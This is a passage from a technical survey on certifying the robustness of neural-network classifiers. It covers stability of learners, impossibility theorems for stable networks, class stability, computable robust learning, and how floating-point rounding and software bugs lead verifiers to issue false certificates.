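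In the logic, a statement that is robust at an input is also robust at every input in some open set around it. Local robustness with a fixed radius doesn't always carry over to nearby inputs in this way. For example, if ties in the example network count as class A, the ball of radius 0.75 around (1, 0) is stable, but the ball of the same radius around (1, −t) isn't stable for any t > 0.

Pichler and Tagliaferri also introduce a conditional, "φ robustly implies ψ". It is true if φ is robust at one or more inputs and ψ holds at every input where φ is robust. Without the first condition, a class with no robust inputs would robustly imply everything. In their example, every image that is robustly an 8 should contain two clearly defined circles, although a borderline 8 may have a circle that isn't quite closed. In the example network with ties counted as class A, class A robustly implies a positive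 margin, even though some inputs of class A have a margin of zero. They give axioms for the logic and prove them sound and complete, so the derivable statements are exactly those that hold in every model.

The definition is very weak if "open" has its usual meaning. Any input off the boundary then counts as robust, even if it is a billionth of a unit away, because a small enough ball still fits. Pichler and Tagliaferri similarly criticise an earlier logic based on ordinary distances, saying that it labels too many models as robust. They propose building the open sets from labelled data instead. A developer could mark clear images of stop signs as inputs that the classifier must recognise robustly, while accepting errors on signs in very bad weather. The smallest family of open sets that meets these requirements then determines which inputs count as close to each other. One would still need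 a verifier to establish that a particular network answers "stop sign" for every input in such a set.

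## Stability of training: added data and the search for stable networks

The class that a classifier assigns to an input depends on the training examples as well as the classifier's design, and a slightly different set of examples might have changed it. Crook and colleagues treat this as a question about a learner, which they define as a computable function that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a classifier.

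A learner is computable and therefore continuous, so if it assigns x to class A, it still does after every training example moves by a small enough amount. The allowed amount depends on x, because near the decision boundary a slight shift can change the class. Continuity doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same when someone adds an example, because the number of examples can't change by a small amount.

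Neural-network training fits this definition only roughly. It usually starts from random weights, so the random seed has to count as part of the learner. Le and Cao's digit networks showed how much the seed alone can matter. The slope of a ReLU also jumps at zero, so a tiny change in the data can make the weights follow a different path during training.

### Adding one example

The function robustPoint takes an input x, a list of training examples and a learner:

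- It returns 1 if x keeps its class whichever labelled example we add.
- It returns 0 if some added example gives x a different class.
- In all other cases it gives no answer.

A second function, robustRegion, returns 1 if robustPoint returns 1 everywhere in a region, and 0 if robustPoint returns 0 somewhere in it.

Crook and colleagues prove that both functions are computable if the input space and the region are compact and overt. As with fixedValue, compactness lets a program prove that no added example changes the class, and overtness lets it find one that does. The theorem applies only if added examples are restricted to a bounded region such as a closed square, because the whole plane isn't compact.

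For example, a simple learner averages the positions of each class's examples and assigns an input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, with examples of class A at 1 and 3 and of class B at 7 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is at 5. Adding a B example at 0 moves the boundary to 3.67, and adding an A example at 10 moves it to 6.33. No other single example moves it further in either direction. So robustPoint returns 1 for inputs below 3.67 or above 6.33, and 0 between these limits, except that it gives no answer at 5 or at the limits, where ties occur. If added examples could lie anywhere on the line, one placed far enough away could change the class of any input.

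Crook and colleagues illustrate the effect with a support vector machine in the plane. This learner picks the line with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, so a few examples near the boundary determine its position. When they add one example at (18, 0), the line swings considerably. They then try other positions for the added example, recompute the line each time, and mark the points that could end up on either side. A computer can try only finitely many positions, so some points that aren't robust may go unmarked.

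They interpret a lack of robustness to one added example as a sign that the training set is too small. A result of 1 doesn't show that the class would stay the same if an example were removed or relabelled. For a neural network, testing even one added example requires another training run.

### Sparse and dense training data

It is hardly surprising that x changes class if we add x itself to the training data with a different label. Crook and colleagues therefore define a third function, SprsOrDns, which ignores added examples close to x. The user chooses a distance ε and a number N:

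- The data are sparse at x if adding up to N examples, all more than ε away from x, can produce two classifiers that give x different classes.
- The data are dense at x if x gets the same class however we add up to N examples at distance ε or more.

The function returns 0 for sparse, 1 for dense and no answer otherwise. It is computable if the input space is a computably compact metric space. The two conditions treat distance ε differently because searching for harmful examples requires an open set, while proving that none exist requires a compact one. For the same reason, locallyConstant treats the surface of a ball differently from its inside.

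In the example with averages, the input 4 has class A, and adding a single example changes that class only if the added example has class B and is below 2. Inputs can't be negative, so the furthest such example is at 0, which is 4 away from the input. With N = 1, the data are therefore sparse at 4 if ε is below 4 and dense if ε is above 4.

When ε is above 4, the input 4 is dense but not robust. The support vector machine also produced such points with ε = 5. Crook and colleagues write in one place that density implies robustness, but for N = 1 their definitions make robustness imply density instead, because if no added example can change the class of x, then no distant one can.

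They also define a test called doesDeviate, which returns "true" if a learner trained on a list with no repeated inputs ever gives a training example a class other than its label. A program can confirm that this happens but can't in general confirm that it never does. Deviating isn't always a fault, because a good learner may disregard labels that look wrong.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm finds

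The functions above are used to examine a given learner. A further question is whether any learner can find networks that are both accurate and stable. Baader and colleagues proved that accurate, certifiable networks exist, but their theorem doesn't show how to train them.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can Stable and Accurate Neural Networks Be Computed?*, proved that good networks can exist even when no algorithm can compute them. Their networks are not classifiers. They reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in a fast MRI scan. The task is to find an image that fits the measurements while keeping the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients small. For every whole number K above 2, there is a family of such problems for which suitable networks exist but algorithms face three limits:

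- No algorithm can produce networks accurate to K digits for the whole family, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 2 digits with a number of training examples fixed in advance.

A small example shows where such limits come from. Suppose we minimise |x1| + |x2| subject to a1·x1 + a2·x2 = 1, where a1 and a2 are both very close to 1. If a1 is larger, the solution is (1/a1, 0), which is close to (1, 0). If a2 is larger, the solution is close to (0, 1). An algorithm that receives only approximations of a1 and a2 may never be able to determine which is larger. It can answer (½, ½), which is about 0.71 from both solutions, and no other answer is closer to both. The theorem's training data include approximate solutions, but these are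 solutions for the approximate measurements, so they don't determine which case is the true one.

Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, explains the difficulty by noting that a point can nearly reach the minimum value and still be far from every solution. In the tiny problem, for example, the sum at (½, ½) is almost exactly the minimum.

Colbrook and colleagues also trained two types of network on 8,000 examples. For the family with K = 3, the errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026, so both networks were accurate to two digits but not three. Raising the precision of the measurements from 2^−10 to 2^−30 did not reduce the errors.

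The theorem concerns families of problems built to be difficult, so it doesn't imply that training fails on typical ones. Under conditions that MRI measurements often meet, Colbrook and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes stable networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and the image. They also explain that if two very different images give almost the same measurements, a network that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable, whatever algorithm computes it, because a tiny change in the measurements switches its output from one image to the other.

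Some impossibility results concern a network's weights rather than the function it computes. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the weights with the lowest loss for a certain shallow architecture, but this doesn't rule out finding a good approximation of the function. Boche and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find one if the training data came from an unknown network of a given architecture, with weights below a known limit and a Lipschitz continuous activation function. The network it finds matches the unknown one to any chosen precision, both at the training inputs and in balls of computable radius around them. If the training inputs form a fine enough grid, the balls cover the whole region, but for images such a grid would need far too many points.

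### Accurate networks that must be unstable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, construct classification data in which the correct class depends only on the first coordinate and alternates from one data point to the next. The second coordinate equals a tiny number δ for one class and zero for the other, so a network can classify all the data correctly by ignoring the first coordinate and dividing the second by δ. But an attacker can then change the network's answer by shifting the second coordinate by δ, which leaves the correct class unchanged.

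A stable network would have to use the first coordinate, which requires more neurons. Along a line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons has at most 11 straight pieces. The predicted class can change at most once on each piece, so the line has at most 12 stretches of constant class. If 100 data points on the line alternate between two classes, such a network misclassifies at least 44 of them.

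The theorem applies to any fixed ReLU architecture. For suitable distributions, if the training and validation sets together contain enough random examples, the following statements very probably all hold:

- Some network with this architecture classifies every example correctly.
- For every network with this architecture, there is a tiny perturbation of at most two coordinates that makes it misclassify several examples at once.
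- A network with a different architecture gives the correct class throughout a small ball around every example.

For these data, no training method, including adversarial training, can make a network of the fixed size both accurate and stable, because the theorem covers every possible choice of weights. The size of a stable network must grow with the dataset, which Bastounis and colleagues call "variable dimensions". They conclude that standard deep learning can't solve the problem, because it fixes the architecture before training.

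That conclusion is too broad for ordinary practice. The theorem needs a number of examples at least proportional to

[(N1 + 1)(N2 + 1) ⋯]^(3/2),

where N1, N2 and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this expression is already about a billion. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons it is about 10^45, far more than any dataset could contain. Developers also tend to use larger networks for larger datasets, and certified training with fixed architectures does produce networks that are provably stable around many real images. The proof does identify a plausible cause of instability, though. A network may rely on a feature that predicts the class well in the data but that a tiny perturbation can alter.

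Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a program that receives the training inputs as approximations can't always compute the outputs, on these inputs, of a fixed-size network whose loss is close to the lowest possible. The same data provide an example. If δ is zero, the second coordinate carries no information, and every network of that size misses some label by at least one half. If δ is positive, however small, some network of that size fits every label. A program that has read finitely many digits can't distinguish these cases, and a randomised program can do little better than guess. The obstacle therefore comes from the approximate inputs, not from training getting stuck at a poor solution, and it would remain even if the program were given every correct label.

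### Measuring the stability of a whole classifier

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, argue that the usual measure of stability, the Lipschitz constant, doesn't suit classifiers. It works for scores, but class labels jump at the decision boundary, so a classifier with two or more classes on a connected region has no finite constant. If there is a gap between the classes, the constant is finite but depends on the numbers used as labels. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times larger without changing how the classifier separates the inputs.

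They propose class stability instead, which adds up the distance to the decision boundary over a whole region M:

S(f) = ∫ h(x) dx over M,

where h(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class. Inputs outside M count as a separate class. A second version ignores exceptions that have zero volume, such as isolated points. The table applies both versions to three classifiers that Liu and Hansen use as examples, all defined on the numbers from −1 to 1.

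| Classifier | Class stability | Ignoring exceptions of zero volume |
|---|---|---|
| The class changes only at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, but with the opposite class at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The same, but with the opposite class at every irrational number | 0 | 0.5 |

The second version can't distinguish the three, even though the last classifier has both classes in every interval, however short.

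Liu and Hansen prove that for any classifier on a bounded, closed region and any ε > 0, some network agrees with it at every input more than ε from the decision boundary. So if an input lies at distance r > ε from the boundary, the network's answer stays constant within any distance less than r − ε of that input. They also prove that a network can have almost the same class stability as the classifier (in the version that ignores exceptions of zero volume) while disagreeing with it only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. This second result alone does not guarantee any particular stable radius at a given input.

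These theorems don't contradict the result of Bastounis and colleagues, because they allow the size of the network to depend on the classifier. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can compute such networks.

### How many parameters stability requires

Class stability in this form weights every part of the region equally, and for images most of the region is meaningless noise. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead average the distance to the boundary over the data distribution. They then ask how large a network must be to fit its training data and still have high class stability.

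Their main theorem concerns a finite family of classifiers with two classes. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly is almost constant over most of the data. Normally distributed data have this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also assumes that every classifier in the family makes some errors on new data, for example because some labels are wrong. If a classifier's training error is lower than the family's lowest possible error on new data by at least ε, then with high probability its class stability is less than the larger of

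(3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)).

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input coordinates, c is a constant that describes the data, and K is a fixed constant. p is the logarithm of the size of the family and roughly corresponds to the number of parameters in a network. The bound holds because a stable classifier changes its answer too rarely to have much chance of matching random errors in the labels, so only a very large family is likely to contain one that does.

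Von Berg and colleagues conclude that a network needs about n·d parameters to fit its data and be highly stable. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, this would be about 154 million. The number could be much lower if real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixel values. Having enough parameters is necessary but not sufficient, so a large network can still be unstable. The theorem doesn't apply if the family contains a classifier that makes no errors.

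Isoperimetry also limits stability, whatever the size of the network. If a classifier assigns half of the data to class A and half to class B, the distance to class B is zero for half of the inputs and changes slowly between inputs, so its average must be small. The same is true of the distance to class A, and together these limit the class stability to about 3.4·√(c/d). The theorem's bound is already of this order when p equals n, so for such data it gives no reason to increase the number of parameters from n to n·d. Von Berg and colleagues mention that their approach extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which matters because the classes in a mixture can lie further apart.

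They also extend the theorem to infinite families, using the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score whose sign determines the class and L is its Lipschitz constant. This is the average radius that a Lipschitz certificate gives, so it can't exceed the class stability. The extension needs this quantity because class stability alone doesn't prevent a small change in the weights from changing the classifier completely. For example, the score w·tanh(x) changes sign only at x = 0 for every nonzero w, but moving w from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the class of every input except 0.

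Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each, until they reached at least 99% training accuracy. For the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, class stability and accuracy on new images both rose with width and then levelled off, though accuracy stayed around 50%. Common measures based on the size of the weights didn't follow accuracy as closely as class stability did. Convolutional networks showed the same rise in stability.

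These results fit the theory but don't test the n·d requirement. The largest of the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had about 36 million parameters, well short of n·d, which is about 154 million. Class stability is NP-hard to compute exactly. The distances to the boundary came from attacks, which can miss closer counterexamples, so the true stability may be lower.

### Learning robustly with a program

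Learning theorists study the same problem in terms of how many examples a learner needs. A family of classifiers is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if a learner that sees enough random examples very probably returns a classifier whose error is close to the lowest in the family. The same number of examples must be enough for every distribution of the data. In the robust version, an input counts as an error if the classifier assigns the wrong class to it or to any allowed perturbation of it.

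Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, also require the learner and the classifiers it returns to be programs that always halt. They call this robust CPAC learning (C for "computable"). Their inputs are whole numbers or pairs of whole numbers, and each input has its own, possibly infinite, set of allowed perturbations. In the examples below, a program can always check whether one input is an allowed perturbation of another.

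The robust loss of a classifier at a labelled input is 0 if the input and all its perturbations get the correct label, and 1 otherwise. A program can compute the ordinary loss by running the classifier once, but computing the robust loss may require checking infinitely many perturbations. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a family of classifiers can be robustly learnable in the statistical sense and have a computable robust loss, yet not be robustly learnable by any program. They also show that a program can robustly learn some families that don't meet both conditions.

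In one example, the robust loss is computable but learning fails. Each classifier in the family is defined by two numbers, i and j, and gives class 1 to the inputs (i, 0), (i, 1), …, (i, j) and class 0 to everything else. The perturbations of (i, 0) include every (i, k) for which program i is still running after k steps. The classifier defined by i and j is robustly correct at (i, 0) with label 1 if program i has halted by step j + 1, which is easy to check. But the family contains such a classifier only if program i halts, and no program can decide this for every i. Gourdeau and colleagues use this fact to prove that no program can robustly learn the family if it must return a member of the family and the data may contain unavoidable errors. If some classifier in the family fits the sample robustly, a program can find one by trying them in turn.

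Another example shows that learning can succeed even when the robust loss isn't computable. The inputs form rows, each belonging to a logical formula. A perturbation can turn the first input in a row into any later input that represents a proof of the formula. Each classifier gives class 1 to all rows before a certain row, and possibly to the beginning of that row. Computing its robust loss can require deciding whether the formula has a proof beyond the point where the class changes, which no program can always do. But a classifier that splits a row never does better than one that gives the whole row class 1. The learner can therefore consider only classifiers that don't split rows, whose losses are computable.

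A family of classifiers may be robustly learnable in the statistical sense, and learnable by a program when there are no perturbations, yet not be robustly learnable by any program. Suppose every classifier in the family gives all odd numbers the same class, and the perturbations of the even number 2i include odd numbers exactly when program i halts on input i. Let 2i have label 1 and 2k have label 0. To be robustly correct, a classifier must give the odd numbers class 1 if program i halts and class 0 if program k halts. When at most one of them halts, some classifier in the family is robustly correct, but to choose it a learner must find out which program halts, and no program can always do this.

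The learner fails here because it must return a member of the family. For this pair of inputs, a program outside the family could classify each odd number 2j + 1 by running program i for j steps and returning 1 if it halts and 0 otherwise. Gourdeau and colleagues also construct an example, with data that no classifier in the family fits perfectly, in which a learner fails even if it can return any program.

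All of these examples depend on infinite perturbation sets that encode undecidable problems. Undecidability doesn't arise for an l-infinity ball around an 8-bit image, because the ball contains finitely many images. It also doesn't arise for a ReLU network with exactly known weights on a ball of real-valued inputs, because a complete verifier can compute the robust loss.

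## When a proof over real numbers meets floating-point arithmetic

A complete verifier can decide any local robustness question for a ReLU network with exactly known weights, but its answer applies to a network that computes with real numbers. A computer running the network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function.

Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Between about 67 million and 134 million, the only numbers it can represent are multiples of 8. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 therefore rounds back to 100,000,000, and

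(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

whereas

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order determined by a software library. To save time, the library splits the sum into parts, adds them up on different processor cores, and combines the results. The split depends on the hardware, the library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes at once. On a graphics processor (GPU), the parts can also finish in a different order each time, so one machine may give two results for the same input. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations despite such differences, notes that some systems force a reproducible result, but that this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

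The differences are usually tiny. The error in a 32-bit sum of n products is at most about n/2^24 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 3,072 products, this bound is about 0.02% of that sum, so the error can change the class only where the margin is very small. A certificate can still be false because the verifier rounds its own bounds, because the deployed network differs from the one in the proof, or because the verifier has a bug.

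### Rounding inside the verifier

If the lowest margin in a ball is −0.00000001 and rounding lifts the verifier's computed bound above zero, the verifier certifies an unstable ball. In 2021, Zombori and others built a network that caused this error in a complete verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Rounding can also invalidate Lipschitz certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes work by Jin and others, who found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had made too large.

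The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 becomes the interval from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves the interval from 0 to 8, which contains the right answer, 1, but is very wide. With 64 bits, the same calculation gives exactly 1. Arbitrary-precision arithmetic lets a program use as many digits as it needs to make the interval narrow enough, but it is much slower because processors have no built-in instructions for it.

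Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, who introduced the tightest robust approximation, used arbitrary-precision intervals to compute a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that accounts for every rounding error. The method scales poorly because it has to split the input region into small boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

Most verifiers lack such protection. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for the network and their own calculations. PyRAT's developers promise sound rounding, but only when the tool runs on a CPU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

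### When the deployed network computes something else

Better arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the second problem. If a verifier evaluates the sum above in the order that gives 1, outward rounding produces an interval that contains only 1. That interval is correct for real numbers, but a deployed network that adds in the other order gets 0.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every result the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval propagation is practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the network can add in any order, the verifier's interval misses a possible result for some sums. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues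 suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they do little more than interval arithmetic.

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and misclassified almost everything in others. They ran the altered networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (1 or 10). On a GPU with PyTorch, one network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one by one.

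They then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of these images. When the harmful behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic, all ten configurations missed it. In three other networks, it depended on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected it in the easiest network, four in the next and none in the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes to luck, since those methods do not guarantee detection.

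The hardest network showed no faulty behavior in any of the eight environments, so its certificates were false only for orders of addition that the experiment didn't produce. All of these networks were built as attacks, so they show a risk of using networks from untrusted suppliers, but not how often rounding invalidates the certificates of ordinary networks.

In 2021, Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding can cause complete verifiers to produce false certificates for ordinary networks. They looked for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary was almost exactly the certified radius. Lipschitz certificates can also be false, even though they usually understate the robust radius and so leave some room for error. Murray tested them on three ordinary networks, using a certifier that computes in exact fractions, and found 30 false certificates for each network, but only at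 l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

Murray attacked every certified test image at the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. A certificate can fail only if the rounding errors at the two inputs together exceed the certificate's slack, and in ordinary 32-bit networks these errors are far too small. But an attacker who controls the weights can make them larger. Murray altered the digit network to increase its rounding errors about a millionfold without changing its Lipschitz constants. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% were false.

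Rounding also makes it harder to agree on what counts as a counterexample. The annual verification competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could both be correct under this rule, because one tool could prove a ball stable while another returned an input just outside it. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input and ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, they accept the answer but don't use it to overrule another tool's proof. For the example network at (1, 0) with radius 0.74999, the lowest margin is 0.00002, so they would accept the corner where it occurs as an answer but wouldn't use it to overrule a proof.

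### Hidden counterexamples and software bugs

A verifier based on a correct proof can still have bugs in its code. These bugs are hard to notice on difficult problems because a false certificate looks like a true one until someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou certified every case in a set of image classifiers. No other tool could refute any of these certificates, but they later turned out to be unsound.

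In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built test problems with known answers. They chose random inputs, picked a point near the edge of the ball around each one, and trained a network to misclassify that point by a small margin. They also used adversarial training to make the network answer correctly at the other points an attack tried. They kept a counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, which helps explain why attacks missed them.

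Any certificate for one of these balls is false. The tests exposed errors in three tools:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT issued false certificates for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. When they split on neurons, both tools certified 10 of the 20 balls with hidden counterexamples in these networks.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified all 10 such balls in one tanh network and 19 of 20 in two vision transformers, a type of image classifier.

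The first error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. When neighbouring patches overlapped or left gaps, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Comparing verifiers with each other can miss such an error, because two tools that share faulty code can agree on a false certificate. The cause of Marabou's error is unknown, but its developers suspect a problem in how it exchanges data with an external solver.

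Zhou, Shen and colleagues found no false certificates from PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, and none from any tool on the plain ReLU networks without average pooling. Such tests can't prove a verifier sound, because a bug may affect only cases the test networks don't contain. The test set must also include problems without planted counterexamples, or a tool could pass by never certifying anything. The original collection includes such problems, but Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in the version used in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. Another set of problems in the competition was made by turning 100 logical formulas into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Half the formulas have a solution, so half the correct answers are certificates.

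Errors remain common. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The new tool Agate had 955 of these, partly because of a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

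### Proofs that another program can check

A user doesn't have to trust a large verifier if it outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check. In the example network, splitting on h2 was enough to certify the l-infinity ball of radius 0.7 around (1, 0). The proof consists of that split and, for each case, a list of inequalities to combine into a contradiction.

If h2 is on, a counterexample would need 2·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0. Using the ball's limit x2 ≥ −0.7 twice reduces this to 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false. If h2 is off, it would need 1.5 ≤ 0, which is also false.

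The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the inequalities add up as claimed. It doesn't need to search for the split or the multipliers, and it can use exact fractions. The verifier can use fast, imprecise arithmetic to find the proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

Checking can still take a long time, because the proof must contain a contradiction for every case the verifier examined. Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that existing methods of producing proofs only work with particular verifiers and can't test others. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs of stability from every tool. A checked proof rules out errors caused by rounding or bugs in the verifier, but it usually still applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

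### A certifier with verified code

For some methods, developers can prove the certifying program itself correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for Lipschitz certificates, which need only a small program. They wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification.

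They had found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published with their GloRo Nets:

- If some layers had very small weights, a bug could make the computed Lipschitz constants far too small. On a digit network altered to exploit this, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
- If all classes had exactly the same score, the program certified the input at any radius. Such an input is a tie, so its robust radius is zero.
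- For extremely small weights, rounding could turn a Lipschitz constant into zero, which makes every radius look safe.

The original method also estimated each layer's norm (the most the layer can stretch an l2 distance) from below. An estimate that is even slightly too low can lead to a false certificate.

Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, is never smaller than the norm they wanted to bound. The program repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Each step squares the norm. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the square root n times.

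The first layer of the example network has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is √2, or about 1.414. The Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of 2. One step lowers this to 1.68, two steps to 1.54 and three steps to 1.48. After 12 steps, the bound is less than 0.01% too high. If the program stops early, the certified radius is smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still valid.

The Dafny program computes with exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts off digits after each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. At radius 0.3 it certified 95.74% of the digit images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program, so the unverified program's flaws made almost no difference for a network that nobody had manipulated. Exact fractions make the program slow. Computing the norms took 20 minutes for a network that classifies clothing and many hours for a CIFAR-10 network, although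 each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. The proof also assumes a few standard facts about matrices, and the specification covers only ReLU networks without added constants.

### Certificates for the rounded network

The false certificates that Murray found came from this verified program. Its proof is correct, but its specification describes a network that uses exact real arithmetic. A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't help, because a network with rounding has no Lipschitz constant. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 0 at x = 4 and 8 at the next larger number, so the smallest possible increase in x raises the output by 8.

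Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. An input x is certified at radius ε if

m̂(x) − Lε − E1 − E2 > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin the deployed network computes at x, E1 bounds its rounding error at x, and E2 bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball. Subtracting E1 from m̂(x) gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting Lε extends this bound to the exact margin anywhere in the ball, and subtracting E2 extends it to the margins the deployed network computes there.

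The error bounds build up layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error before a layer, then the largest possible error after it is

αD + β,

where α is slightly larger than the layer's norm and β covers the layer's own rounding. The term β grows with the size of the numbers that enter the layer. The program must also prove that no number becomes too large for the format.

In the example network at (1, 0), E1 and E2 add up to less than 0.000003 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the certified l2 radius falls by less than 0.0000015 from 0.75. In 16-bit arithmetic they add up to about 0.02, and the radius falls to about 0.74. Real networks lose more of their certified radius because they have more layers and longer sums. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. The last column uses tighter error bounds, obtained by running the network on each image in 64-bit arithmetic.

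| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

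The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its input vectors are long relative to the radius ε. The rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowed change in the margin grows with ε. For CIFAR-10, the input vector is about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for the letters. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since a network of the same design lost only 0.83 percentage points on a 62-class version of the letters.

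The new test rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It certified nothing for the altered networks, and nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where the error bounds become too large. In 64-bit arithmetic it lost no certificates. It runs faster than the earlier program because it computes the norms in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on the error. For CIFAR-10 this takes 19.5 seconds instead of tens of hours.

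Other verifiers that account for the network's rounding certify fewer inputs. ERAN, the only other public one Murray knows of for networks of this size, has a 32-bit mode that certified at most 0.02% of the images on four of five image networks. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to each product, and these allowances build up through the layers. Another approach translates the network into an ordinary program and applies general software verification tools, but these solve few problems even on small networks.

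Murray's bound on rounding error holds for every order of addition, which answers part of the objection by Szász and colleagues. It still assumes a known precision and standard rounding, so it doesn't cover hardware that merges operations or adds in a different precision. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, though the formal version covers only one order of addition. The Python program that issues the certificates has no formal proof of correctness. AI systems helped develop the theory and its formal proofs. Rocq checks every proof step regardless of who wrote it, but a person still has to check that the formal theorem matches the intended claim.

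### What floating-point networks can represent

Rounding does not, in principle, limit how robust a network can be. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network computes exactly the function's rounded values, and interval propagation gives their exact minimum and maximum on every box. Unlike the theorem for real numbers, this one doesn't require a continuous function, because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs and the network can match the rounded value at each one.

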